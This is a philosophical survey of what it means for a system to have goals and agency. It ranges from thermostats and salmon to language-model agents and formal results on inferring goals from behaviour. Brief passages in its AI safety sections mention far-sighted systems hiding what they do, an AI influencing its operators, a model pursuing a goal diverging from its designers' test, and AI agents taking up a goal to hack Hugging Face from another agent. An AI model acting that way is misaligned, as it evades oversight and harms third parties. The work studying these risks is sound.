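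A defender could weaken the claim and say that only a self-maintaining system can have goals, though a particular goal may work against its survival. The salmon is consistent with this weaker claim. But its journey succeeds when it reaches the spawning ground, even though it dies as a result, so survival cannot define success in this case. Something else must define it, such as a state inside the salmon that represents the stream, and a machine could have such a state without maintaining itself.

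### The torpedo's purpose

In 1943, cyberneticists argued that a homing torpedo has an intrinsic purpose and a gun does not. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine's goal exists only in its user's mind. After launch, the torpedo will turn when the target ship turns, even if the crew that fired it have changed their minds or died. Predicting its course requires knowing what it is following, which may differ from what anyone wants it to follow.

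A torpedo has no stake in its goal, since it gains nothing from a hit and destroys itself in the process. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, suggest a way to accept this and still say that the torpedo pursues a goal, by distinguishing goal-directed from self-directed behaviour. On their theory, a swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current is moving in a goal-directed way, because something outside the swimmer guides the movement. A swimmer who heads out to escape noisy children is both goal-directed and self-directed, because the swimmer's own wants control the movement.

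The first example stretches the word "goal", since the swimmer may be struggling to reach the shore. The distinction still usefully separates control from benefit. Babcock and McShea hold that a bacterium with no food gradient to follow has more agency than one following a gradient, because less of its behaviour is under outside control, even though the bacterium without a gradient will eventually starve.

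### Having a goal and having an interest

Suppose an engineer gives a thermostat a battery that fails permanently in the cold, and then the ability to rebuild its own worn parts. It now has to keep the room warm to continue existing. Its set point and its response to an open window are the same as before, but a cold room now harms it. On the face of it, the engineer has given the thermostat an interest in reaching a goal it already had.

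Defenders of the requirement can point out that the battery also helps with the candle case. If the candle warms only the thermometer, the battery freezes, so controlling the reading alone is now, in a sense, a failure for the thermostat itself. A stake can therefore help identify the goal when behaviour and mechanism leave several candidates open. But the result may be wrong. For Wright's plankton, a standard based on survival identifies the goal as safety from predators, which is the function of the behaviour, when the goal may be only a certain level of light.

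The origin of a goal may bear on whether a system has one, or only on whose interests the goal serves. If a stored reference value or a represented outcome is enough to define failure, the thermostat has a goal that serves the occupant. But if failure must leave the system worse off, the goal is the occupant's and the thermostat is one of the means to it. The salmon and the torpedo support the first view, because each has a definite target that it can miss but does not benefit from hitting.

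## Definitions of agency in AI and philosophy compared

An agent is something that acts, and most definitions of agency include the pursuit of goals. These definitions differ in their criterion for goal pursuit and in what else they require. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, sees a tension between the word's use in philosophy and its use in AI, where researchers often describe agents without assuming that they have experiences or moral responsibility. A thermostat is an agent by the definition in the best-known AI textbook, but it falls far short of the requirements of the theory that most philosophers of action start from.

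### Belief, desire and guidance

In Donald Davidson's 1963 theory, a person acts when a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it together cause what she does. For example, someone acts when she flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will provide it. Dickinson's tests are designed to detect simpler versions of these two states in rats. Davidson later argued that only creatures with language have beliefs, which would exclude rats however they performed in the tests.

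Davidson also saw that having the right causes is not enough to make a movement intentional. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not let go on purpose. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out how a desire and belief must cause a movement for it to be intentional.

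In 1978 Harry Frankfurt proposed that a movement is an action if the agent is guiding it while it is under way, regardless of what caused it. An agent can guide a movement without intervening. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but she is still guiding the car if she is ready and able to intervene.

Frankfurt distinguished guidance by an agent from guidance by a mechanism inside it. A person's pupils widen as the light fades and adjust if it changes again, so their movement has a purpose, but the person does not guide it. He thought animals could be agents too. A walking spider guides its own legs, but if a boy ties strings to them and pulls, they may move in the same pattern without the spider guiding them.

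Feedback is therefore not enough for agency on this account, because the pupils have it too. The whole creature must do the guiding. This requirement is hard to apply to a thermostat, which consists of little more than its control mechanism, so there seems to be no difference between the mechanism guiding the heater and the thermostat guiding it.

Tyler Burge extended agency to single cells in 2009. A paramecium swims by beating its hair-like cilia in a coordinated way, and Burge counts this as primitive agency even though the cell represents nothing. It counts because the whole organism produces the movement through its own capacities and such movement serves its needs. Burge keeps Frankfurt's distinction between whole and part but does not require belief or desire. A torpedo also moves as a whole under its own power, so only its lack of needs could exclude it.

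### Tomasello's feedback controllers

The psychologist Michael Tomasello bases agency on the control loop. *Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) argues that some organisms evolved to operate as feedback control systems because no organism can be born ready for everything it might meet. These systems pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their actions are working. Tomasello's *The Evolution of Agency* distinguishes four types of agency among the ancestors of humans. Agency was goal-directed in early vertebrates, became intentional in early mammals and rational in early apes, and early humans came to share it.

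Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that anyone trying to make AI more human-like could learn from this series. According to a second-hand summary, You On AI Field Guide's *Goal-Directed Agency*, under his argument a thermostat is a simple goal-directed agent because it compares the room's temperature with a target and acts to reduce the difference, but large language models are not, because they respond to prompts and do not maintain goals.

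This ranking makes sense if the feedback loop is what counts, but a thermostat does not decide how best to warm the room, and Tomasello's description of an agent includes such decisions. The contrast also fits a chatbot that answers a single question better than it fits a language-model agent, which runs a command, reads the result and tries something else if the command failed. That process is also a feedback loop, in which the written record of the task carries information from one step to the next.

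*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) draws the contrast differently, by comparing brains with language-model agents. In a brain, prediction is one of many abilities that help regulate behaviour, and the parts that predict are not separate from those that control muscles, store memories and process the senses. Developers of language-model agents first train a network to predict text, then add further training, tools and software to coordinate them. Both systems have a control loop, but they differ in how it came about and how tightly its parts are connected.

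### Agents in AI textbooks

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. It then sorts agents by how they choose their actions, with an automated taxi as the running example.

- A simple reflex agent follows fixed rules about what it currently senses, such as braking when the brake lights ahead come on.
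- A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of things it cannot sense at the moment, such as a car in its blind spot.
- A goal-based agent stores a description of the situation it is meant to reach, such as being at the passenger's destination, and works out which actions would lead there.
- A utility-based agent also grades outcomes, so it can trade speed against safety.
- A learning agent uses feedback on its performance to improve how it chooses.

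In Russell and Norvig's classification, the thermostat, the cyberneticists' standard example of goal pursuit, is only a reflex agent. Goal-based agents have to predict the results of their actions, which is close to acting on a represented outcome. Russell and Norvig allow any of their four designs to learn, so learning is not a fifth level above them. A thermostat that tuned its own gain would still be a reflex agent, and a chess program with fixed scoring rules is goal-based even though it does not learn.

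Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, compares utility-based agents with a model from neuroscience called active inference, in which the goal is a probability distribution *g* over the observations that the agent would like to receive. One can translate this goal into a utility function by adding up logarithms over the time steps *t*:

*u* = Σ log *g*(*xₜ*),

where *xₜ* is the observation at time *t*. If *g* gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold, each warm moment is worth −0.11 and each cold one −2.30, so the agent has a reason to put on a coat. The models differ in how they treat information. A utility maximizer values it only as a means to better outcomes, while active inference also rewards the agent directly for expecting to learn something. Because *g* covers observations, not states of the world, a candle under the thermometer would satisfy such a goal,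 as it would in Powers's theory.

In 1996, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser set out to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that belongs to an environment, which it senses and acts on over time. Its actions must serve an agenda of its own and influence what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify because its output normally has no effect on its later input. Franklin and Graesser accepted a thermostat as an agent of the simplest kind. A heater that responds only to an outdoor thermometer does not qualify, since warming the building does not change the outdoor reading. Their definition therefore requires a feedback loop but not a stored reference value, and it leaves open what makes an agenda the system's own.

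*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* gives four classical properties of artificial agents: autonomy, reactivity, proactivity and social capability. It describes today's "agentic AI" as a revival of these properties through language models. Proactivity, or taking the initiative, is still the least established of the four. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that most current systems begin work only when a request, schedule or other outside event triggers them, even if the work that follows is elaborate.

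Ferreira's example is a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. Feedback can keep the assistant on course towards a goal, but it cannot determine which of these matters most or whether to interrupt the user. Ferreira therefore makes agency depend on five elements: perception, intent, a judgement of what matters, constraints on what the system may do, and feedback. A system that lacks any of these is not an agent, and systems that have all five can be agents to different degrees. The definition suits assistants with many competing tasks, but it is demanding as a general account, because a torpedo with a single target has nothing to prioritise.

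### Definitions from AI safety

Researchers concerned with the risks of AI want to know how a system will behave in circumstances that nobody has tested. Five expectations about goal-directed systems recur in their work:

- A goal must be something narrower than any utility function whatever, because some utility function fits every possible behaviour.
- The goal should explain the behaviour better than a description of the mechanism does.
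- The system should adapt to new circumstances.
- It should take distant consequences into account.
- It should pursue its goal efficiently, though it needs only a minimal ability to reach it.

Only AI safety researchers expect a goal-directed system to consider distant consequences. By the psychologists' standard, a rat pressing a lever for a pellet it will eat in two seconds is fully goal-directed. Safety researchers care about longer horizons because a system that considers only immediate results has less reason to gather resources or hide what it is doing. That is a good reason to study far-sighted systems, but it doesn't show that short-sighted ones lack goals.

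In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo broke goal-directed agency into six traits, each a matter of degree. The system understands that it is part of the world and affects it. It considers many possible plans, chooses among them by the value of their outcomes, and takes account of large or distant effects. Its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best, and it adapts that plan as things change. Most of these traits concern planning, so a thermostat scores close to zero on the list even though it controls temperature very well.

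The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separable from the machinery that pursues it, so replacing the goal would redirect the same machinery. A messy system pursues its apparent goal through a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and its desires are hard to tell from its beliefs and skills. Carlsmith illustrates this with two applicants for a job on a factory farm who are equally able in general. One cares about animals and wants to give the wages to charity, while the other enjoys the work. The first would probably do the job worse despite trying hard, because his compassion would interfere.

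Carlsmith relates messiness to behaviour that philosophers call "sphex-ish", after a digger wasp. In the usual story, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow and goes inside to check the burrow before bringing the cricket in. Each time an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away, she drags it back and checks the burrow again. Her behaviour serves a goal only while conditions stay close to normal. Carlsmith places people somewhere in the middle of this scale. They can plan an unfamiliar task, but they also find themselves taking a cookie because they happened to pass the jar.

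A messy system can be more competent than a clean one. A bond trader with well-trained instincts may do better than one who reasons out every trade, though the same instincts could fail in another market. A clean system can also be very simple. A thermostat's dial only sets the target temperature, so turning it changes the device's goal without changing anything else about how it works. By this measure, a thermostat is cleaner than a person, although it lacks the general ability to reason about means that Carlsmith has in mind.

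*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the range of actions open to a system. Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and reasoning. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another when nothing apart from that preference favours either. For example, a chess program that aims to win could just as easily have aimed to lose.

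They apply this idea to programs that sort items into classes. A program that has simply learned to give accurate probabilities has no goal, because the data determine what it should learn. If its designers give errors about one class twice the weight, it has a preference. Having a preference in this sense is a much weaker condition than persistence or plasticity, since the program does nothing to bring about what it prefers. Bengio and colleagues call a system agentic only if it has all three parts, so this program would not qualify, because it takes no actions.

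### The test cases compared

The table shows how the criteria apply to the test cases, with the homeostat added. "Disputed" means the answer depends on how one interprets the criterion.

| System | Reaches the same end despite changes | Uses an error or reward signal | Selects by trial and error | Acts on a represented outcome | Goal predicts better than mechanism | Has a stake in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
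| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Clock | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Homing torpedo | Yes | Yes | No | No | Disputed | No |
| Homeostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| Rat before overtraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rat after overtraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | No |

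Whether the thermostat acts on a represented outcome depends on what counts as a representation. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines a belief as a representation of what things are like and a desire as a representation of a target state. On these definitions, the thermometer reading could just about count as a belief and the dial setting as a desire. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* adopts a stricter account, on which a belief must be able to combine with other beliefs and with different desires. The thermostat's reading doesn't meet this condition because it can only operate the switch, whereas a person who knows that the hall is cold can use this to decide where to store milk.

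The torpedo and the thermostat raise the same difficulty in the prediction column, because a short rule such as "turn towards the louder side" covers everything the torpedo does. The problem takes another form for the homeostat. Its settings come from a table of random numbers, so nobody without the table can predict which one it will try next, but anyone can safely predict that the magnets will probably end up within their limits. The shortest description of the mechanism, "keep changing the settings until the magnets stay within the limits", already contains the goal, so although the goal seems to help with this prediction, it may add nothing to that description.

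Assuming that an overtrained rat wants food predicts its behaviour well until someone spoils the food. Unlike Dennett, List would regard this predictive success as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. List can therefore say that the earlier predictions were correct even though a desire for food did not cause the rat's behaviour.

The language-model agent has more disputed entries than any other system. It usually received a reward signal only during training, though it may read error messages while it works. It can change its approach after a failure, but it is unclear how far the results determine what it keeps. Whether it represents an outcome depends partly on its stage of development. According to Bengio and colleagues, a network that has only learned to predict human text has no goal of its own. It acquires goals from further training, or from a text that describes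 a goal, in which case it writes what a person with that goal would probably write.

Dung disagrees about the first stage, suggesting that the best way to predict the behaviour of a sufficiently complex model of this kind is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. This fits badly with his view that a pocket calculator does not have the goal of calculating correctly, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. The same seems true of a network that only predicts text, since it produces an answer and does nothing to make the next text easier to predict.

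Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because they operate within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. This description fits the torpedo better than a language-model agent, which can receive a new task in words at any time. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent, not a human, gave it to them. Formosa and colleagues could reply that training fixed the agents' tendency to adopt such goals, but the same reasoning would count against the agency of an employee whose upbringing taught her to do what her manager asks.

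### Why the criteria do not form a ladder

Levine describes agency as increasing from a thermostat through a chess engine to a human being, and then asks what increases. The table seems to support a simple answer. If we leave out the language-model agent and count only the clear cases of "Yes", we can order the other systems from the clock through the marble, the thermostat and torpedo, and the homeostat to the two rats, so that each system meets every criterion met by those before it.

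This order depends on the choice of examples, because some systems meet a supposedly higher criterion and fail a lower one. Someone who goes for a run to get fit, and turns back at the first drop of rain, acts on a represented outcome but shows hardly any persistence. Someone who writes a will also acts on a represented outcome, but she will never receive a signal of whether it came about. A chess program that never learns chooses moves by their predicted results but has not selected its methods by trial and error. The language-model agent also breaks the order. Its goal predicts its behaviour better than a description of its mechanism does, which is not clearly true of the torpedo, but the torpedo undoubtedly steers by an error signal.

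Dung accordingly describes a system by a profile with five separately graded dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness** begins with seeking certain states in many situations, and at higher levels requires choosing actions by the value of their predicted outcomes.
- **Autonomy** is the ability to start acting without someone else's prompting and, at higher levels, to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
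- **Efficacy** is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- **Planning** requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, as in Butlin's account of minimal agency, and increases with the length of the plans.
- **Intentionality** is acting for reasons, which Dung links to having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons.

On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. In many comparisons, neither system meets this condition. For example, a robot that chooses its movements entirely at random starts its own movements and affects the world, but it has no goal. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, may plan and reflect as well as anyone but has almost no efficacy. The dimensions can also change separately. Connecting a language model to tools that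 run code or send messages raises its efficacy without changing the network.

Dung treats the dimensions as partly dependent on one another. He holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent, so the random robot's movements do not count towards agency. He also divides goal-directedness into two levels, with the upper building on the lower. The example of the runner who turns back calls this ordering into question. She meets the upper level's requirement by choosing according to predicted outcomes, but she fails part of the lower level because she does not keep to her aim when something gets in the way.

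Other writers use different dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality to build "agentic profiles" of AI systems, because each dimension raises its own governance questions. *Agency from a causal perspective* discusses eight dimensions and gives the example of satellite navigation systems, which are somewhat goal-directed but have no drive to preserve themselves. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also suggests using several dimensions instead of seeking one canonical definition. Writers can also mean different things by the same term. Ferreira considers an AI that learns a game by playing against itself autonomous because it acts on nobody's behalf, whereas Dung would ask whether it starts acting unprompted and how much it has learned.

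Separate dimensions of agency can be combined into a single score, but someone has to decide how. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues, 2017), a paper on artificial limbs, adds them up. The attributes it counts include following a fixed rule, adapting over time, having a goal, and treating the user as someone who adapts and has goals. A controller that learns to recognise patterns of muscle activity gets a higher total for adapting, even if it has no goal of its own.

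Suppose that we score a locked-in person and a robot vacuum cleaner on Bengio and colleagues' three parts, using invented numbers:

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in person | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The person scores higher than the vacuum cleaner if we add the scores, but doubling the weight of affordances gives her 6 and the vacuum cleaner 7. Under Dung's rule, neither ranks above the other. Bengio and colleagues require an agent to have all three parts. They do not calculate a score, but this requirement works more like multiplication than addition, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. They argue that removing any one part from an AI system would be enough to prevent most ways of losing control of it, and adding up the parts would hide this.

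As a general definition of agency, it gives the wrong answer about the person with locked-in syndrome. Bengio and colleagues say she has zero affordances, but that an AI confined to an isolated computer has some because it can influence its human operators. A person who can communicate with her eyes can do the same. If we raise her affordance score from 0 to 0.5, her product is 4.5, which is again higher than the vacuum cleaner's.

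## Whether behaviour alone can show a goal

An observer who can change a system's circumstances may learn a great deal about its goals, even when its existing behaviour reveals nothing about them. For example, nobody watching a person with locked-in syndrome could tell that she was composing a letter in her head. If someone gave her a device that turns eye movements into words, her aim would soon become obvious.

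Almost everyone accepts that behaviour is evidence of goals. They disagree about whether observing a system's behaviour under every possible condition would reveal everything that bears on whether it has a goal. Dennett comes close to saying it would. On Okasha's proposal it would not, because having a goal depends on an inner state, and two systems might behave alike even though only one of them has that state.

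### Missing objects and failed attempts

The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that the cyberneticists' definition of purpose fails when the goal object does not exist. A cat may crouch in front of a mousehole with no mouse in it. Its behaviour cannot be correlated with a mouse or corrected by signals from one, but the cat is still waiting for a mouse. Okasha thinks that a salmon whose home stream has dried up raises the same problem for any definition based on feedback alone. He adds that a system's actual behaviour usually fits many possible goals, so even a successful journey does not show which goal the salmon was pursuing.

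Formal measures have the same difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Because every route is equally good, the mouse's MEG score for getting cheese is zero whether it searches each corner or wanders at random. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a low score is only a lack of evidence for a goal. An observer could also measure the mouse against a different target, such as visiting unsearched squares, but would first have to guess that it is searching.

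Incapacity can also hide a goal. A stone that wanted something would behave like any other stone, because it couldn't act on the desire. A weak chess player who wants to win may make the same blunders as a strong one who wants to lose. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the best player at a poker table, who may lose through bad luck but would probably have won with different cards.

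### What counterfactual tests can settle

Someone who thinks behaviour alone can show a goal can answer most of these cases by asking what the system would do in other conditions. The cat will pounce if there is a mouse in the hole, and the salmon will swim up the stream if it is refilled. If both chess players are given a position with an obvious winning move, only the one who wants to win will play it. The poker example supports this reply, since anyone can find out how good the player is by watching more hands. Devaluation experiments on rats also test behaviour under changed conditions.

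Okasha grants that hypothetical behaviour may help, but thinks it better to appeal directly to internal factors. One reason is that an observer has to decide which hypothetical conditions count. The salmon would stop at its refilled home stream, but it might also stop at a different stream that smelled the same. The observer would then have to decide whether the salmon had mistaken that stream for home or had succeeded in finding the smell.

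*Portia* spiders seem to show that behaviour can mislead even a careful observer. When something blocks the way to its prey, a *Portia* appears to study the terrain and then takes a detour, even though this means losing sight of the prey. It looks as if the spider has planned a route, but Okasha reports Louise Barrett's account of experiments in which it was following a simple rule. At each moment, the spider chooses its direction according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and in its usual surroundings this produces the most direct route.

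Yet researchers could discover this from the spider's behaviour, without examining its internal workings. If the spider follows the rule, misleading horizontal lines should send it the wrong way, whereas a spider with a plan of the route should cope better. The case therefore shows that behaviour in ordinary surroundings can mislead, but it doesn't undermine behavioural experiments. It is also evidence only against planning, because a spider that finds its way by a rule of thumb could still have the goal of reaching its prey.

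A lookup table is a harder case. Suppose someone records what a planning system would do in every possible situation, then builds a second machine that just looks up the recorded answer. If the planner receives one of ten possible readings at each step, and its choice may depend on all the readings so far, the table needs more than 10²⁰ entries to cover 20 steps. Nobody could build it, but it is logically possible, and no behavioural test within those 20 steps could tell the two machines apart. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine in 1981 to argue that intelligence is more than a capacity for intelligent behaviour.

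One reply is that a longer test would expose the table, and that any real system which behaves well over long periods is too small to contain such a table. This is a good practical argument, but it relies on the system's size, which is a fact about its inside. The other reply is to accept that the table has the planner's goal. The two machines would still differ in how easily someone could redirect them, as do the heater that stores its target temperature and the one that relies on an installer's table.

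### What a capable agent must know

Two theoretical results from 2025 clarify how behaviour relates to internal structure. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. Such a world model estimates, to within some margin of error, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

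The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that releases a ball with probability 0.3, and researchers want to recover this number without touching the lever. They give the robot a goal that it can satisfy either by turning left and then getting at most *r* balls from ten pulls, or by turning right and then getting more than *r*. The robot's first move shows which option it has chosen.

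| *r* | Chance of at most *r* balls | Chance of more than *r* balls | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left when *r* goes from 2 to 3. That is the best place to switch only if the lever's probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the researchers now know that probability to within a tenth. With 100 pulls, they would know it to within about a hundredth. By repeating the procedure for other actions and states, they can reconstruct the whole environment.

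Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate *δ*. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 reaches each goal with at least 90 per cent of the highest probability that any agent could achieve. If *p* is the true probability of some transition and *n* is the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle at this standard, the error in the recovered probability is at most

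√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For *p* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have learned the probability just as accurately if it can keep to that rate on sequences of 901 sub-goals. The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for rare events, because the error can be large relative to a very small probability.

The result rests on several assumptions.

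- The environment has a finite number of states, its probabilities do not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state of the environment and has at least two actions to choose from.
- It takes a goal as an input, and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.
- Its failure rate stays below the limit for every goal in the relevant set.

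*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these restrictions, extending the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. For randomized agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. The paper also shows that the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original statement of the theorem suggests.

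Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on an agent that violated their last assumption by failing completely at some goals. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, they still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer sequences of goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that optimise only for the next step. Such an agent needs only to pick the action most likely to produce the desired state, which doesn't require knowing how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices were perfect.

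The theorem lets an observer infer something about what is inside an agent from its choices alone. But it applies equally to a lookup table that copies a general planner's choices for every goal. The table contains the information in the sense that anyone could work it out from the entries, but it never uses that information to predict anything. Richens and colleagues accordingly claim only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

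The procedure also assumes that the agent's goals are known. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world. Inverse planning, which includes many methods for inferring goals, derives the goal from the policy and the model. Richens and colleagues derive the model from the policy and the goal. An observer who knows neither the agent's goal nor its model of the world cannot use any of these methods without further assumptions.

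### Predicting an agent in new conditions

The other result shows that there are limits to what an observer can infer from behaviour, even under generous assumptions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts as if guided by a causal model of the world and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it, and that the observer can see the utility it obtains. They then ask which decisions the observer can rule out in a new environment.

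Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments so as to make as many patients as possible recover. Recovery depends partly on blood pressure, which is good in two-fifths of patients. Now a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Two models of the disease agree perfectly about ordinary patients but disagree about these new ones:

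| Patients | Recover with treatment A | Recover with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models differ only in what they imply would happen if the drug improved the blood pressure of the other three-fifths of patients. The system's past decisions are compatible with either model because its data include no such case. It will choose treatment B for the new patients if it uses the first model and treatment A if it uses the second, so an observer who knows its goal still cannot predict its choice.

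If most patients had already had good blood pressure, the new situation would be closer to the familiar one, and past behaviour might rule out one of the treatments. Watching the system in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no past behaviour can rule out any decision if the observer knows that the environment will change but not how.

The most important result for inferring goals covers the case where the observer cannot see the agent's utility. In training, the system might have come to pursue its own notion of health, which usually agrees with the medical test its designers use. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, past behaviour places no limit on what the system will prefer in a new environment. If the observer can assume that the system counts at least 90 per cent of patients who pass the test as healthy,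 past behaviour places some limits on those preferences, though looser ones than if the observer could see the utility.

The two theorems are compatible. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can reach every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. But it may need that knowledge to adapt when the environment changes.

Bellot and colleagues' results limit what an observer can conclude from behaviour already seen. A hospital could learn more by giving the drug to a few patients and watching what the system decides. So in principle, someone who thinks behaviour alone can show a goal can always ask for another test. But people often want to know a system's goal because they cannot safely test it in the situation that worries them.

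### Whether a system uses the abilities it has

Experiments on language models have tried to deal with the problem of incapacity. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

(*actual* − *random*) / (*full use* − *random*),

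where *actual* is how well the model does, *random* is how well it would do by choosing actions at random, and *full use* is how well it would do if it used all its relevant abilities.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five that were each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained some error. The researchers tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights just as accurately when choosing blocks.

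As an invented example, if random choice gives towers of 15 centimetres on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17, and its towers reach 16.5, then its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measurements allow.

Other tasks required models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to carry out such a plan while 20 per cent of their actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted them. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements to find out which blocks were tallest, although most could estimate heights reasonably well when that was their only task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet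 and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities.

Those models are now well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method still improves on treating every failure as evidence that a model isn't pursuing the goal. But it infers abilities from behaviour on separate parts of the task, and combining the parts may require a further ability that a model lacks. A model may therefore score low because it isn't disposed to make the extra measurements, or because it loses track of why they are needed. The score also covers only the goal that the experimenters assigned, so a model that consistently pursued a different goal, such as finishing quickly, would score low on building towers.

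### Two proposals for looking inside

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) was an early attempt to find goal-directedness inside language models. Xu and Rivera started from the idea that a goal-directed policy does well under sparse rewards, where most states earn nothing. Such rewards favour a system that looks ahead. As a rough equivalent for language models, they trained versions of Llama-2-7B on maths problems, with a training signal from either every token (a word or word fragment) or a single token chosen at random. A classifier then learned to tell the two versions apart from their internal activity.

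The classifier also worked on versions trained with a different set of maths problems, and it placed models trained on ten fragments between the two extremes. It had clearly detected a lasting effect of how the models were trained. This does not show that it detected a goal, because a model that receives its training signal from a single word does not have to plan further ahead than one that receives it from every word.

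Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this kind of search can succeed, since different systems, or even one system, may realize the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its parameters. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because sorting items is hardly pursuing a goal, and a classifier may fail to read raw parameters even when the network's activity as it runs is easy to interpret.

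Kagan and colleagues look for something more basic than a particular goal. They argue that judging a system by its outward performance risks mistaking mimicry for agency, and they sort systems by how they process information.

- A Class I system passes on its input, perhaps scaled up or down and with some noise, so that someone who knows how it works could recover the input from the output. It has no memory.
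- A Class II system may have a memory and may transform its input irreversibly, but the rule by which it does so stays fixed.
- A Class III system changes its own rule as a result of its earlier activity.

Under this proposal, a system must belong to Class III to be an agent, but membership alone is not enough. The homeostat belongs to Class III because it changes its own connections, and a rat belongs because it learns. A frozen network with a fixed rule for choosing moves does not belong, however far ahead it plans.

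The thermostat shows how hard the classes are to apply. Kagan and colleagues list the ordinary on/off thermostat as an example of Class I, but put "bang-bang" thermostats, which also only switch on and off, in Class II. Class II fits their definitions better, since knowing that the heater is on isn't enough to work out the exact temperature.

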